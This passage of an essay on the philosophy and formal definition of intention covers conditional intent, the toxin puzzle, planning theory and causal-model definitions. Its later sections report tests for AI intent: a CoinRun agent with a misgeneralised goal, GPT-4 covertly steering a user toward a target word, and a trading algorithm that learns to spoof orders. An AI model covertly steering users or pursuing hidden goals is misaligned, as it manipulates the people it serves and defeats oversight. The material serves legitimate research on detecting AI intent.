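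A harder case is a landlord settled on a very general aim, such as always doing what is worth most to it. Burning the building at 25 would be one way to pursue this aim, whether or not the landlord has noticed. Similarly, a cook may be settled on following a recipe to the end without having read the last page. If that page calls for saffron, she will add it. But it would be odd to say she already intends to, since she might not have any and has no reason yet to buy some. Her general aim makes it predictable that she will form the intention, as on the external reading.

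Ludwig worries that Ferrero's account makes all intentions conditional and so loses a useful distinction. When Ludwig intends to order apple pie, he assumes the restaurant won't catch fire before the waiter comes. He treats this assumption as background to his intention, which is simply to order apple pie. Ferrero admits he has become uneasy about including so many conditions in what people intend, but he thinks Ludwig goes too far in excluding every condition the agent regards as settled.

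Ludwig's distinction fits how the landlords behave. The resolved landlord watches the payout because it doesn't know whether the payout will pass 20. It may also assume that the building won't collapse first, but it doesn't regularly check the foundations.

### A carjacker's plan

In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether a conditional intention to kill was enough for a serious crime. François Holloway and an armed accomplice followed cars until they parked, and the accomplice threatened to shoot the drivers unless they handed over their keys. Holloway punched one driver who hesitated, according to a summary by StudyBuddy Pro, a study site for law students.

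Federal law defined carjacking as taking a vehicle from someone "by force and violence or by intimidation" and "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's syllabus, Holloway's accomplice testified that they had planned to take the cars without hurting the drivers, but admitted that he would have used his gun if anyone had given him a "hard time". According to the Federalist Society, the trial judge told the jury that the required intent could be conditional, so the government could establish it by proving that the defendant intended to cause death or serious harm if the drivers refused to give up their cars. The jury convicted Holloway.

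The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, argued that the law was concerned with the robber's state of mind at the moment he demanded or took the car. He added that robbers who are set on hurting the driver even if he cooperates are only a small part of the problem Congress was trying to address. Stevens also relied on earlier authority that a robber can't escape a charge by making his violence depend on a condition he has no right to impose, such as the driver's obedience.

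Justice Antonin Scalia replied that people don't use the word "intent" in this way. If a friend is seriously ill, you would say that you intend to go to his funeral if he dies, not that you intend to go to his funeral next week. Scalia accepted that we may leave a condition unstated when we expect and hope that it will be met, but he thought we never do so when we hope that it won't. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate dissent, noted that the federal criminal code, unlike some state codes, had no general provision defining intent to include conditional intent. He thought this usage wasn't well enough established to presume that Congress had it in mind.

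Scalia's funeral example shows that leaving out the "if" can be misleading, but not that a robber who has decided to shoot anyone who resists lacks a conditional intention. Scalia said that such a robber has an intent to kill if resisted, and denied only that Congress meant this by "intent". So the justices could agree about the robber's state of mind and still disagree about the law.

Neither side needed the output definition. The U.S. Supreme Court said that an empty threat would count as intimidation but would not by itself prove the required intent. Suppose a robber is bluffing and has never thought of pulling the trigger, but he would panic and fire if a driver grabbed his arm. If the driver grabbing his arm is a relevant input, the output definition implies that he intends to kill when he demands the keys. On the majority's view, he would intend to kill only if he had already decided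 to shoot in that situation.

The accomplice testified, "I would have used my gun if they had given me a hard time." This might describe a plan he had in the car park, or it might be his later guess about what he would have done. The jury instruction required a plan. Lawyers use the term "ulterior intent" for an intent to do something beyond the forbidden act itself, such as killing the driver whose car one takes. The computer scientist Hal Ashton has tried to define ulterior intent for algorithms.

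### A million dollars for an intention

The robber may do something he never intended to do. It is less clear whether an agent can intend to do something it won't do when the time comes. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that an eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money.

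A reliable brain scanner will check whether you intend to drink. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to give you the intention or arranging for someone to punish you if you don't drink.

The money may be harder to win than it looks. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that, so you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you realise this tonight, it is hard to see how you could be settled on drinking. Kavka concludes that we can't form an intention just because having it would be useful, and that what we can intend depends on our reasons for the act itself.

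Most commentators have asked whether it would be *rational* to intend to drink. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele points out that the puzzle also raises questions about intending itself. The billionaire doesn't care whether your intention is rational, so however irrational you were, you would still have to work out how to form it.

Suppose a man who doesn't think ahead sincerely resolves at midnight to drink the toxin, and the scanner detects his intention. The next afternoon he sees that the money is already in his account and pours the toxin away. Given what he learned and how he reasons, his computation was never going to output "drink". Yet he did intend at midnight to drink it, just as people often intend to get up at six and then stay in bed.

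The careless man can intend to drink the toxin only because he is wrong about what he will do. An agent that knew its own program and saw that it would pour the toxin away couldn't intend to drink it. So an agent can intend an act that its computation wouldn't output, but apparently only if it isn't certain of that.

Functional decision theory, which has an agent choose as though it controlled the output of the function it computes, recommends drinking the toxin if the scanner's result depends on that output. Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, and the scanner correctly detects whether you are going to drink 99% of the time:

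| What your function outputs tomorrow | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Drink | 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $980,000 |
| Don't drink | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |

A causal decision theorist would not drink, because drinking costs her $10,000 whatever is in her account. A functional decision theorist would drink, and if she knew at midnight that she would, she could sincerely intend to. But her reason to drink depends on the link between what the scanner detects and whether she drinks. If she could reliably have the intention at midnight and lose it by the afternoon, as the careless man does, functional decision theory would recommend that instead.

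### Threats nobody wants to carry out

In an earlier article, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka discusses a similar problem about conditional intentions. Suppose a leader can probably prevent a terrible attack on her country only by intending to retaliate if it happens. Retaliating would kill a great many innocent people and would do no good once the attack had happened.

The leader hopes that she will never have to retaliate, but she can still have a conditional intention to do so. Ferrero's example is Masetto, who intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, Zerlina. Masetto would much rather Don Giovanni didn't try, and he can do his best to prevent it while remaining ready to beat him. The leader is in a similar position, except that her intention is also meant to prevent the attack.

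Kavka argues that it may be right for the leader to intend something that it would be wrong for her to do, because her intention has good effects that don't depend on her carrying it out. Her case is then an exception to the plausible principle that if an act would be wrong, it is wrong to intend it.

But it isn't clear that a good and rational leader could have this intention. She knows that after an attack she would see no point in killing innocent people and would hold her fire. As with the toxin, if she knows that her computation would output "hold fire", she can't be settled on retaliating. Kavka concludes that she may have good moral reasons to make herself a worse person, so she can form the intention that protects everyone.

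A leader who follows functional decision theory may not have to change to form the conditional intention to retaliate. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 50, counting deaths on both sides. The enemy predicts her response correctly 99% of the time, and attacks only if it predicts she will not retaliate. If her policy is to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 1% and the expected harm is 0.01 × 150, or 1.5. If her policy is not to retaliate, the chance is 99% and the expected harm is 0.99 × 100, or 99. She therefore chooses to retaliate, and since she knows she would go through with it, she can have the intention. If the enemy attacks anyway, her retaliation adds 50 units of harm.

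This calculation won't persuade someone who thinks that killing innocent people is wrong whatever the expected consequences. It also holds only if the enemy responds to what she would really do. If the enemy listens only to her speeches, functional decision theory recommends bluffing. She would then threaten to retaliate without intending to, like the robber who has no plan to use his gun.

Suppose instead that the leader has never thought about retaliating, but the enemy knows that an attack would make her so angry that she would strike back at once. The enemy has as much reason to hold off as it would if she had planned her response for years. Knowing what she would do is enough to deter it, and the output definition also tests for what she would do. But she has no intention to retaliate. If the billionaire offered her a million dollars for having one, his scanner would not detect it and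 she would not be paid.

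## Intention as a commitment that shapes planning

The billionaire's scanner would have to detect more than a readiness to act in order to find an intention. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman describes intention as a state that has several functions in a person's thinking, most of them before the time to act. A functionalist can use this account to answer the capacity objection. She can agree that the nurse and the caretaker would do harm on some input but deny that they intend it, because readiness to do the harm is only one part of intention's functional role.

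### What an intention does before the act

Bratman thinks intentions control conduct. If a woman intends to post a letter at noon, still intends to when noon comes, and is able to, she posts it. If she had only wanted to post it, she might have acted on some other desire instead.

But an intention also settles the question of what to do. Both landlords would burn their buildings for a payout of more than 20, but only the resolved one has decided to, because the other has never considered the question. The resolved landlord can stop asking what to do about a payout of 25 and start planning how to spend the money.

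Once the resolved landlord has decided on a fire, it has to work out how to start one in a building made mostly of brick. The other landlord doesn't need to work this out, though it might be just as capable of doing so.

Intentions also rule out plans that conflict with them. Suppose a museum offers each landlord 1 unit for a promise to keep some paintings safe in the basement for a year. The resolved landlord can't sincerely make this promise while it keeps its plan, so it either turns the museum down or reconsiders the fire. The other landlord sees no conflict and makes the promise.

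Finally, intentions resist reconsideration. Suppose petrol becomes so expensive that starting a fire would cost 6 units. At a payout of 25, burning the building would now be worth 25 − 20 − 6, or −1. The other landlord works this out when the offer arrives and doesn't burn the building. The resolved landlord made up its mind last winter and may go ahead without recalculating. So two agents that would respond to every payout in the same way today may respond differently once something else changes.

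In this case, the resolved landlord's commitment makes it do something foolish. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, accepts that commitment involves some irrationality, but thinks it still benefits agents with little time to think. A traveller committed to being at the airport by six will try for a second taxi, walk to a better spot or ask a friend for a lift, rather than spend the afternoon reconsidering whether to go to a café instead.

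### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), expressed much of Bratman's theory in formal logic. In their account, the agent chooses some of the worlds that are possible as far as it can tell, and whatever is true in all the worlds it chooses is one of its goals.

A persistent goal is one that the agent gives up only for certain reasons. In slightly simplified notation, P-GOAL(x, p, q) means that agent x has a persistent goal that p come true, where q is its reason for wanting p. All three of these clauses must hold:

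| Clause | In words |
|---|---|
| GOAL(x, LATER p) | x has chosen that p will come true later |
| BEL(x, ¬p) | x believes that p isn't true now |
| BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)) | x won't drop the goal until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false |

Without q, the agent could stop only if it believed that it had succeeded or that success was impossible. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff describe such an agent as fanatically committed.

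An intention to do an act *a* is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

INTEND(x, a, q) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS(a))?; a), q)

The question mark stands for a test and the semicolon for "followed by". So x is committed to having done *a* straight after believing that it was about to do *a*. If the landlord unknowingly burns the building down by knocking over a lamp, that doesn't fulfil the landlord's intention.

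Cohen later used these ideas to build Eva, a conversational program that Cohen and Galescu (2023) describe. In a sample dialogue, a user wants a Covid vaccination, and Eva asks her age to check whether she is eligible. When she asks why it wants to know, Eva explains and then says, "Sorry to have to ask again, but how old are you?" The user's question gave Eva no permitted reason to drop the goal of learning her age, because Eva still didn't know it, could still find it out, and the user still wanted the vaccination. If she had said she no longer wanted it, Eva could have dropped the goal and the rest of the plan for getting her vaccinated. Cohen and Galescu claim only that Eva behaves as though it has intentions, not that it really has them.

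The resolved landlord's intention is harder to write down while the payout is 5. If p is "if the payout passes 20, the building burns", read as a conditional of elementary logic, p is already true because the payout is below 20, and nobody can have a persistent goal that they believe is already true. If p is "the payout passes 20 and then the building burns", the landlord has to choose only worlds in which the payout rises. The landlord might be happy with that, but by the same method Kavka's leader would have to choose only worlds in which someone attacks her country, which she is trying to prevent.

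### Pain at the dentist's

This definition may seem to imply that agents intend every side effect they expect. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) give the example of someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt. Because she believes this, the visit hurts in every world she chooses, so the pain is one of her goals.

But being in pain isn't a persistent goal for her. Suppose the dentist tells her that a new injection might prevent the pain. She no longer believes that it will hurt, so some of the worlds she chooses are now painless, and she has dropped the goal of being in pain. She hasn't felt any pain yet, doesn't think it impossible and has as much reason as ever to see the dentist, so none of the permitted reasons for dropping a persistent goal applies. She was therefore never committed to the pain. A medical student who wanted to find out what the pain was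 like would have kept the goal and refused the injection.

This works only if her belief changes. Singh discusses another of Bratman's examples in *Intentions*, a later book chapter. A pilot intends to bomb a munitions plant and believes the explosion will also destroy the school next door. If he keeps believing this until the bombs fall, he keeps the goal of destroying the school until he believes he has destroyed it. He therefore satisfies all three clauses for a persistent goal, even if he wishes the school were somewhere else. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger acknowledge in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007) that part of the side-effect problem remains in both the original theory and their revision of it.

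The obvious repair is to ask what the pilot would do if he learned that the school might survive. If he would look for another way to destroy it, he intends to destroy it. Both this repair and the output definition rely on what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise, but the output definition depends only on whether the agent would cause the harm, not on whether he would keep pursuing it.

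### Joe and Mars

Singh objects that this kind of commitment is too strong. Joe intends to go to Mars because he wants the history books to mention him as a pioneer. Then he realises how much he would suffer in training, and changes his mind. He hasn't been to Mars, he still thinks he could get there, and he would still like to be in the history books, so he has no permitted reason to drop the goal. Because the BEFORE clause is part of the definition of a persistent goal, it follows that Joe never intended to go. That seems wrong, since people often give up real intentions when they turn out to be too much trouble.

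Singh argues that if Joe could give up the goal whenever its drawbacks became too great, his rule would just be to intend something for as long as it is useful. An agent that followed this rule would have to keep working out what was useful, so its earlier decisions would make no difference. The same would be true of a landlord that recalculated everything each morning. On the planning theory, it might burn down a whole street without ever having intended to in advance.

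Singh suggests that commitment comes in degrees. An agent decides how much effort a goal is worth and reconsiders the goal only after putting in much more than that, or after trying every means that is cheap and safe enough. Under this view, Joe can intend to go to Mars and drop the plan when he finds no cheap way to get there.

The original definition also implies that nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A woman who has just rung an alarm believes she has rung it, so she can't have a persistent goal of having rung it. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend outcomes as well as acts. When she rings the alarm again, she intends to warn whoever is within earshot now, and a lumberjack intends each stroke of his axe to deepen the cut.

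### A cluster of dispositions

The philosopher Carlos Núñez builds a similar role out of dispositions, without the logic. He wants to show that people can intend things they don't control, such as their friends joining them for a beer on Friday. His argument has five steps:

1. Intentions are whatever plays a certain role in an agent's thought and action.
2. So if a state plays that role, it realises an intention.
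3. A person's state plays that role if she has a certain cluster of dispositions towards an end.
4. So anyone with those dispositions towards an end intends it.
5. People can have those dispositions towards ends they don't control, so they can intend such ends.

Núñez assumes step 1 without defending it. For step 3, he takes the role mainly from Bratman and Mele, and proposes three dispositions. The first is to keep the end in view, check progress and adjust what one does, unless one finds a reason to reconsider. The second is to reject any further end one believes would get in the way. The third is to work out suitable means, intend them and take them if one can. A man who intends his friends to meet on Friday will send the invitations, and he may decide not to remind one of them about a debt, because the reminder would keep that friend from coming.

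The third disposition mentions intending, so we can't use the cluster to explain intention to someone who doesn't already know what it is. Functionalists can accept some circularity. Block's table defines S1 partly by S2, and both by inputs and outputs. Similarly, the landlord's intention to burn the building leads to an intention to buy petrol, and eventually to an action.

A more serious worry is that step 4 infers an intention from dispositions, and the capacity objection was that a disposition to do harm isn't an intention to do it. The extra dispositions help in most cases, since the nurse isn't disposed to look for poison and the caretaker isn't disposed to turn down sprinklers. But the objection still applies to the other landlord. An offer of 25 would give it all three dispositions towards burning its building, so it is already disposed to acquire them.

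Núñez could reply that being disposed to acquire a disposition is different from having it, as with the dead wire that would become live when touched. That seems right, but it makes the dispositions harder to test for. Suppose the museum's proposal prompts the other landlord to think about what else it could do with the building. It realises for the first time that a fire would be profitable at 25, decides to keep that option open, and turns the museum down. The resolved landlord would also have turned the museum down, but because of a decision it had already made. If we say only what each landlord would do on hearing the proposal, we can't tell them apart. A functionalist therefore has to say that an intention is a state the agent is already in, and that this state causes it to reject the museum's proposal, look for petrol and eventually start the fire.

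### Is there a state of intending?

Michael Thompson and other philosophers inspired by Anscombe doubt that intention is a state of commitment that shapes planning, because they think intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. On this view, someone who intends to make an omelette is committed to it because she has already begun making it.

This view explains why people who break eggs "because they are making an omelette" also break them "because they intend to make an omelette". If intending to do something is being on the way to doing it, the two explanations are of the same kind. The view also explains why people always seem to intend to *do* something. "I intend to walk home" sounds ordinary, but "I intend that I walk home" sounds like a resolution to make a habit of it.

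Thompson's followers can quickly answer the capacity objection by pointing out that the nurse isn't on the way to killing anyone. But if a man intends to drink wine or beer with dinner, it is hard to say which he is on the way to drinking. The resolved landlord poses a similar problem, because the payout may never pass 20. In *Disjunctivism about Intending*, Yair Levy adds that he can intend to go on sabbatical abroad in three years with no idea what he would have to do to arrange it.

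A functionalist can also account for the facts that favour Thompson's view. If the function of an intention is to guide action, we would expect people to intend actions. And someone making an omelette on purpose normally has the state that guides her in making it, so she can be breaking eggs both because she is making an omelette and because she intends to make one.

Levy allows that an intention for the future may be a state, but denies that a single state of intending is present whenever people act. On his view, a woman acting with the intention of lighting a fire is either lighting one intentionally or making some kind of botched attempt, and the two cases have no mental state of intending in common. He calls this disjunctivism, after a theory of perception on which seeing a dagger and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience, even if the person can't tell them apart.

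Some of Levy's evidence comes from unplanned acts. When a ball suddenly flies past, someone may reach out and catch it without any plan to guide her. Bratman suggests that she may be following a standing policy of protecting herself from flying objects, but Levy replies that this can't explain the first time she catches one.

He also uses Bratman's example of a video game in which a player shoots at two targets, knowing that the game will end as soon as he hits one. Since intentions are supposed to rule out incompatible plans, Bratman denies that the player intends to hit either target in particular, and says that a "guiding desire" directs each shot. This account is awkward when the targets are people. A gunman who fires at two rivals, knowing that his gun will jam once he has hit one, seems to be trying to kill each of them. A planning theorist can say that he intends to kill one or the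 other, but then needs something other than intention to explain why he aims at each.

Levy's main argument is that success and failure play different roles. Someone whose fire won't light may try again, use drier wood or give up, while someone whose fire is burning well may boast about it. A functionalist will say that both people were in the same state and responded to different circumstances. The functionalist can also point to a blindfolded man who tries to raise his arm without knowing that it is paralysed. It may seem to him exactly as if he had raised it. Levy accepts that this case may involve no difference in role, but thinks it is too unusual to show that every act involves a state of intending.

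He also argues that we sometimes lose part of an explanation if we mention only the intention. Suppose a chief executive is interviewing job candidates. The interviews are more likely given "She is expanding the business" than given "She intends to expand the business", because she might intend to expand but hold off hiring if her strategy stalls. That is true, but a broken window is also more likely given "She hit the window with a stone" than given "She threw a stone at the window", and this doesn't show that people who hit windows and people who miss them have different aims. The better explanation may just contain more information about the world outside the agent's mind.

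Levy and Bratman disagree about acts in progress, but they can agree about the landlord at a payout of 5, because no act is in progress yet. Levy explains an intention for the future as a state in virtue of which, if it lasts until the time to act, the agent will either do the thing intentionally or botch it. Read literally, this may cover the other landlord too, because its values are a state that will lead it to burn the building intentionally if they last until an offer of 25 arrives. But Levy also compares an intention for the future to an entry in a mental diary, and the other landlord hasn't made one.

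## Definitions of intention in causal models

Planning theorists look for a state that an agent is in before it acts. Some computer scientists start from the act instead, and use causal models to work out which effects the agent acted to bring about. A causal model is a set of variables, such as whether there is a fire and how much the insurer pays, with equations for how each variable depends on others. To work out what would happen if a variable had a different value, we replace its equation with that value and recalculate the variables that depend on it.

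### Holding an outcome fixed

A man who takes an umbrella only to stay dry would leave it at home if he was going to stay dry anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this thought into a definition. They assume that an agent gives a probability Pr(s) to each hypothesis s about how the world works and what the circumstances are. It also gives a utility to each way things could turn out. The expected utility of an act *a* is

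EU(a) = Σ Pr(s) × u(a, s)

where u(a, s) is the utility of what would happen if the agent did *a* and s were true. Let EU(a′, O fixed) be the expected utility of another act a′ if the variables in O still took the values that *a* would have given them. REF(a) is the reference set, the alternatives with which we compare *a*.

The agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing *a* if and only if some set O′, which includes all of O, meets two conditions:

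1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ fixed) for at least one a′ in REF(a).
2. For every smaller set O* within O′, EU(a) > EU(a′, O* fixed) for every a′ in REF(a).

In words, if the agent could have these results without doing *a*, some other act would be at least as good as *a*, and no smaller set of results would make this true.

The definition includes the larger set O′ to handle agents with several aims. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and who values each death at 50. If the bomb had no effect on Rufus, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply that he intends neither. On the full definition, not planting the bomb is worth 50 with one death fixed and 100 with both fixed. Planting it is worth 100, so the smallest set that makes not planting as good contains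 both deaths, and Louis intends to affect both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use their definition of intending to affect a variable to define intending a particular outcome. An agent intends an outcome if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the outcome is a possible result of its act, and thinks no other possible result has a higher expected utility. A surgeon who operates to affect whether her patient lives therefore intends his recovery and not his death, even if he dies.

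### What the landlord burns for

The landlord values the payout from burning the building at 100 and the tenant's death at −20, so burning it is worth 80 to the landlord. The landlord's only alternative is not to burn it.

| What we hold fixed | Value of refraining | At least 80? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The payout of 100 | 100 | Yes |
| The tenant's death | −20 | No |
| Both | 80 | Yes, but the payout alone is enough |

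The landlord therefore intends to get the payout, and the death is a side effect. The last row shows why the definition needs its second condition. If we hold fixed everything an agent cares about, its act never looks worthwhile, so without that condition every foreseen effect would count as intended.

We can add a variable for the loss of the building, on which the payout depends. If we hold that loss fixed while the landlord refrains from lighting a fire, the insurer pays and the tenant lives, so refraining is worth 100. The landlord therefore intends to destroy the building as a means to the payout.

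Now suppose that the policy is on the tenant's life, and the insurer pays 100 only if the tenant dies. Burning is still worth 80. But refraining with the death held fixed is now also worth 80, because the death brings in 100 and the landlord's dislike of it subtracts 20. The landlord therefore intends the death, although it dislikes the death as much as before. The fire, the amount paid and the person who dies are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the payout depends on the death.

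This makes exact what Version 3 of the output definition left to the phrase "selects it for that reason".

### An offer of 10

When the offer is only 10, under the original policy, burning is worth −10 and the landlord refrains. The definition applies only to the action the agent takes, so it ascribes no intention to burn. If we hold the tenant's survival fixed, burning would be worth 10, which is more than the 0 from refraining. So by this definition the landlord refrains in order to keep the tenant alive, whereas under Version 1 the same landlord intends to kill the tenant.

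Both definitions use counterfactuals, but they change different things. Under the output definition, we change the landlord's input and see whether the landlord burns the building. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep the offer fixed and change what the act is needed for, so under their definition, a readiness to do harm at some other payout doesn't affect whether the landlord intends harm.

The definition also implies that the nurse doesn't intend harm, since she expects her injection to be harmless. It distinguishes the landlord from the caretaker, even though they respond to every letter in the same way. On the day of the last letter, the landlord burns its building for the payout of 25, while the caretaker burns hers to save her daughter. With her daughter's safety held fixed, refraining would be worth 0 instead of −2,000, which is better than the −1,000 for burning. On every other day, neither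 burns anything, and the definition doesn't imply that either intends to.

That is too favorable to the resolved landlord, which decided last winter to burn its building if a good enough offer came. On a day with an offer of 5, it refrains, just like the landlord that has never considered a high offer. The two landlords don't differ in how much they value money or their tenants, so the definition treats their refraining the same way.

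The definition does better if the resolved landlord prepares. Suppose petrol costs 1, the landlord can't start a fire without it, and there is a 10% chance of an offer of 100. Buying petrol is worth 0.1 × 80 − 1, or 7. If we hold the payout fixed at whatever it would have been with the petrol, not buying is worth 0.1 × 100, or 10. By the definition, the landlord therefore buys petrol in order to collect the insurance. But the definition can't be applied to an intention that leads to no preparations.

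Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call their definition of intending an outcome prospective, because we can apply it before the agent acts. We can use it to work out what a landlord would intend by setting a fire, but not whether the landlord has decided to set one. The assumption that agents maximise expected utility also makes it hard to ask whether the landlord has decided. An ideal maximiser would buy petrol as soon as it was worth buying, so the model can't represent a landlord who has never thought of setting a fire.

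### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

The result can depend on which alternatives we put in the reference set. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another that pays the same and pleases his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working itself -1. If we compare his job with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If we compare it with the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money anyway.

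That flexibility seems harmless here, because "Why did you take a job?" and "Why did you take *that* job?" are different questions. It is more worrying when we want to know whether someone is a murderer. Suppose the landlord could light the fire equally well with matches or a candle. If it uses matches and the reference set includes the candle, the candle is already as good without holding any outcomes fixed. The second condition then fails for every set of outcomes, so on this definition the landlord intends nothing, not even the payout. We get the right answer if we leave out the candle and compare lighting the fire with not lighting it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a default such as doing nothing, sometimes together with what society regards as the moral choice, and accept that people may disagree about this.

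A man can also do something without having had a choice. On their account, an agent intends the act itself only if it had at least one alternative and no alternative had higher expected utility. They say that Davidson's climber, whose wish to drop his partner unnerved him until his grip loosened, had no alternative when he let go. This correctly implies that he didn't intend to let go, but we still need a way to tell that his hand opened without his choosing, which was the original difficulty.

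What an agent intends can also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, but a man is standing on it, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision rather than his death stops the trolley. If a single variable covers both, she intends to kill him.

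Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model suits a bystander who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Choosing the model this way seems right, since the question is about her aims. But then we need to know how an agent divides up the world before we can calculate what it intends, and a defence lawyer will have a reason to argue for the finer division.

### Intending an outcome in some circumstances

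*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) found a fault in the step from variables to outcomes. Suppose the landlord has an offer of 100, and its insurer also runs a prize draw. Whether or not the building burns, the landlord has a 1% chance of winning 1,000, which would replace any other payment. Burning is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 − 20, or 89, and refraining is worth 10.

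The landlord burns the building to affect how much money it gets. The best amount the landlord might have after a fire is 1,000. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step, the landlord therefore burns the building intending to receive 1,000, not 100, even though the fire has no effect on whether it receives the 1,000. Ward and colleagues' own example is a program that recommends videos and gets its highest score when the user falls asleep with the app running.

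Their solution is to hold an outcome fixed only in some settings, where a setting is a complete specification of the chance factors in the model. They also replace acts with policies, so that the definition covers an agent that responds to what it observes. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes O in setting e if and only if:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y. For the variables in O, these settings include e.
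2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, Y fixed in those settings) for some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set.
3. No smaller set of variables or settings would be enough.

If we fix the money at 100 only in the setting where the landlord loses the draw, refraining is worth 0.99 × 100 + 10 = 109. This is more than 89, so we don't need to fix anything in the setting where it wins. The landlord therefore intentionally causes a payment of 100 when it loses the draw, but not the prize.

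Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. So agents can't intend what they think they can't influence. This fits the example in which the landlord doesn't know its igniter wire is cut and can still intend a fire.

They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph has a path from its decision through the outcome to something it values. In an example similar to the landlord's, Bob burns his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car. No path leads from the car to anything Bob values, so we can rule out an intention to destroy it without any numbers. We can't do the same for the landlord's case. The landlord minds the tenant's death, so there is a path from the death to the landlord's utility, and we need the calculation to show that the death is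 a reason against the fire.

### Tests on trained systems

Because we rarely know an AI system's utilities, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition. If the system changes its policy when we guarantee an outcome, it was trying to cause that outcome. As before, the set of outcomes and settings must be as small as possible. They prove that this definition agrees with the first for an agent that always adapts optimally and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so. The proof does not cover other systems, and they admit that the definition may ascribe intentions to anything that adapts.

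Ward and colleagues first apply their definition to experiments that other researchers published in 2022. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course for the coin, so they conclude that this agent did intend to get it.

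The comparison is persuasive, but moving a coin isn't quite the same as guaranteeing that the agent gets it. The first agent's behaviour shows at least that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for it to run to the end. Ward and colleagues didn't check whether the coin mattered in combination with other outcomes, because there were too many combinations to test.

They then tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in demonstrations published in May 2024. They gave it a prompt, added words saying that some outcome was guaranteed, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

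| Prompt | What they added or changed | Change in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A user having a suspected heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | From "get emergency help" to advice to take aspirin |
| GPT-4 has the goal of making a user say "banana" | The user suggests a banana | It stops hinting and agrees |
| The same goal | The user suggests an apple | None: it keeps hinting at a banana |
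| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | From translating to refusing |

By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help, and intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". In another trial, the prompt stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and then moved on, as we would expect if it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

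In the translation case, the test taken at face value implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make an explosive. But the added sentence also named the explosive in English, so GPT-4 may have recognised only then what it was translating. Ward and colleagues compare this to a man who runs over a pedestrian without realising that the pedestrian is the uncle he plans to kill. Or GPT-4 may have already understood the instructions, and the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test can't separate these explanations, because adding a sentence to a prompt changes what the model is told as well as what is guaranteed.

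The other results have the same weakness, though the apple is a useful control in the banana case. Ward and colleagues show individual replies and don't report how often GPT-4 would respond in the same way, so the demonstrations illustrate the method more than they measure how GPT-4 tends to respond. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024), a study of self-consciousness in language models, also takes its definition of intention from work by Ward and others.

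### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

Ward and colleagues check their definition against requirements that Hal Ashton drew from criminal law, where some conduct is a crime only if done with a certain aim. A trading program may have learned to spoof, which means placing orders with the aim of cancelling them, even though its owner never intended this. Without a definition of intent for algorithms, a court can't establish that the program was spoofing, and an honest owner can't easily check for spoofing beforehand. Ashton defines intent for these purposes without claiming that algorithms deserve blame or punishment.

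| Kind of intent | What Ashton requires | Landlord example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The agent had an alternative, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its act can cause it, and aims at it | The payout, when it burns the building for 100 |
| Oblique | The agent directly intends something else, and thinks the result is almost certain to follow from its act or its success | The tenant's death in that fire |
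| Ulterior | The agent is committed to a later act in some foreseeable situation, and would then intend the result | The payout, for the resolved landlord with an offer of 5 |

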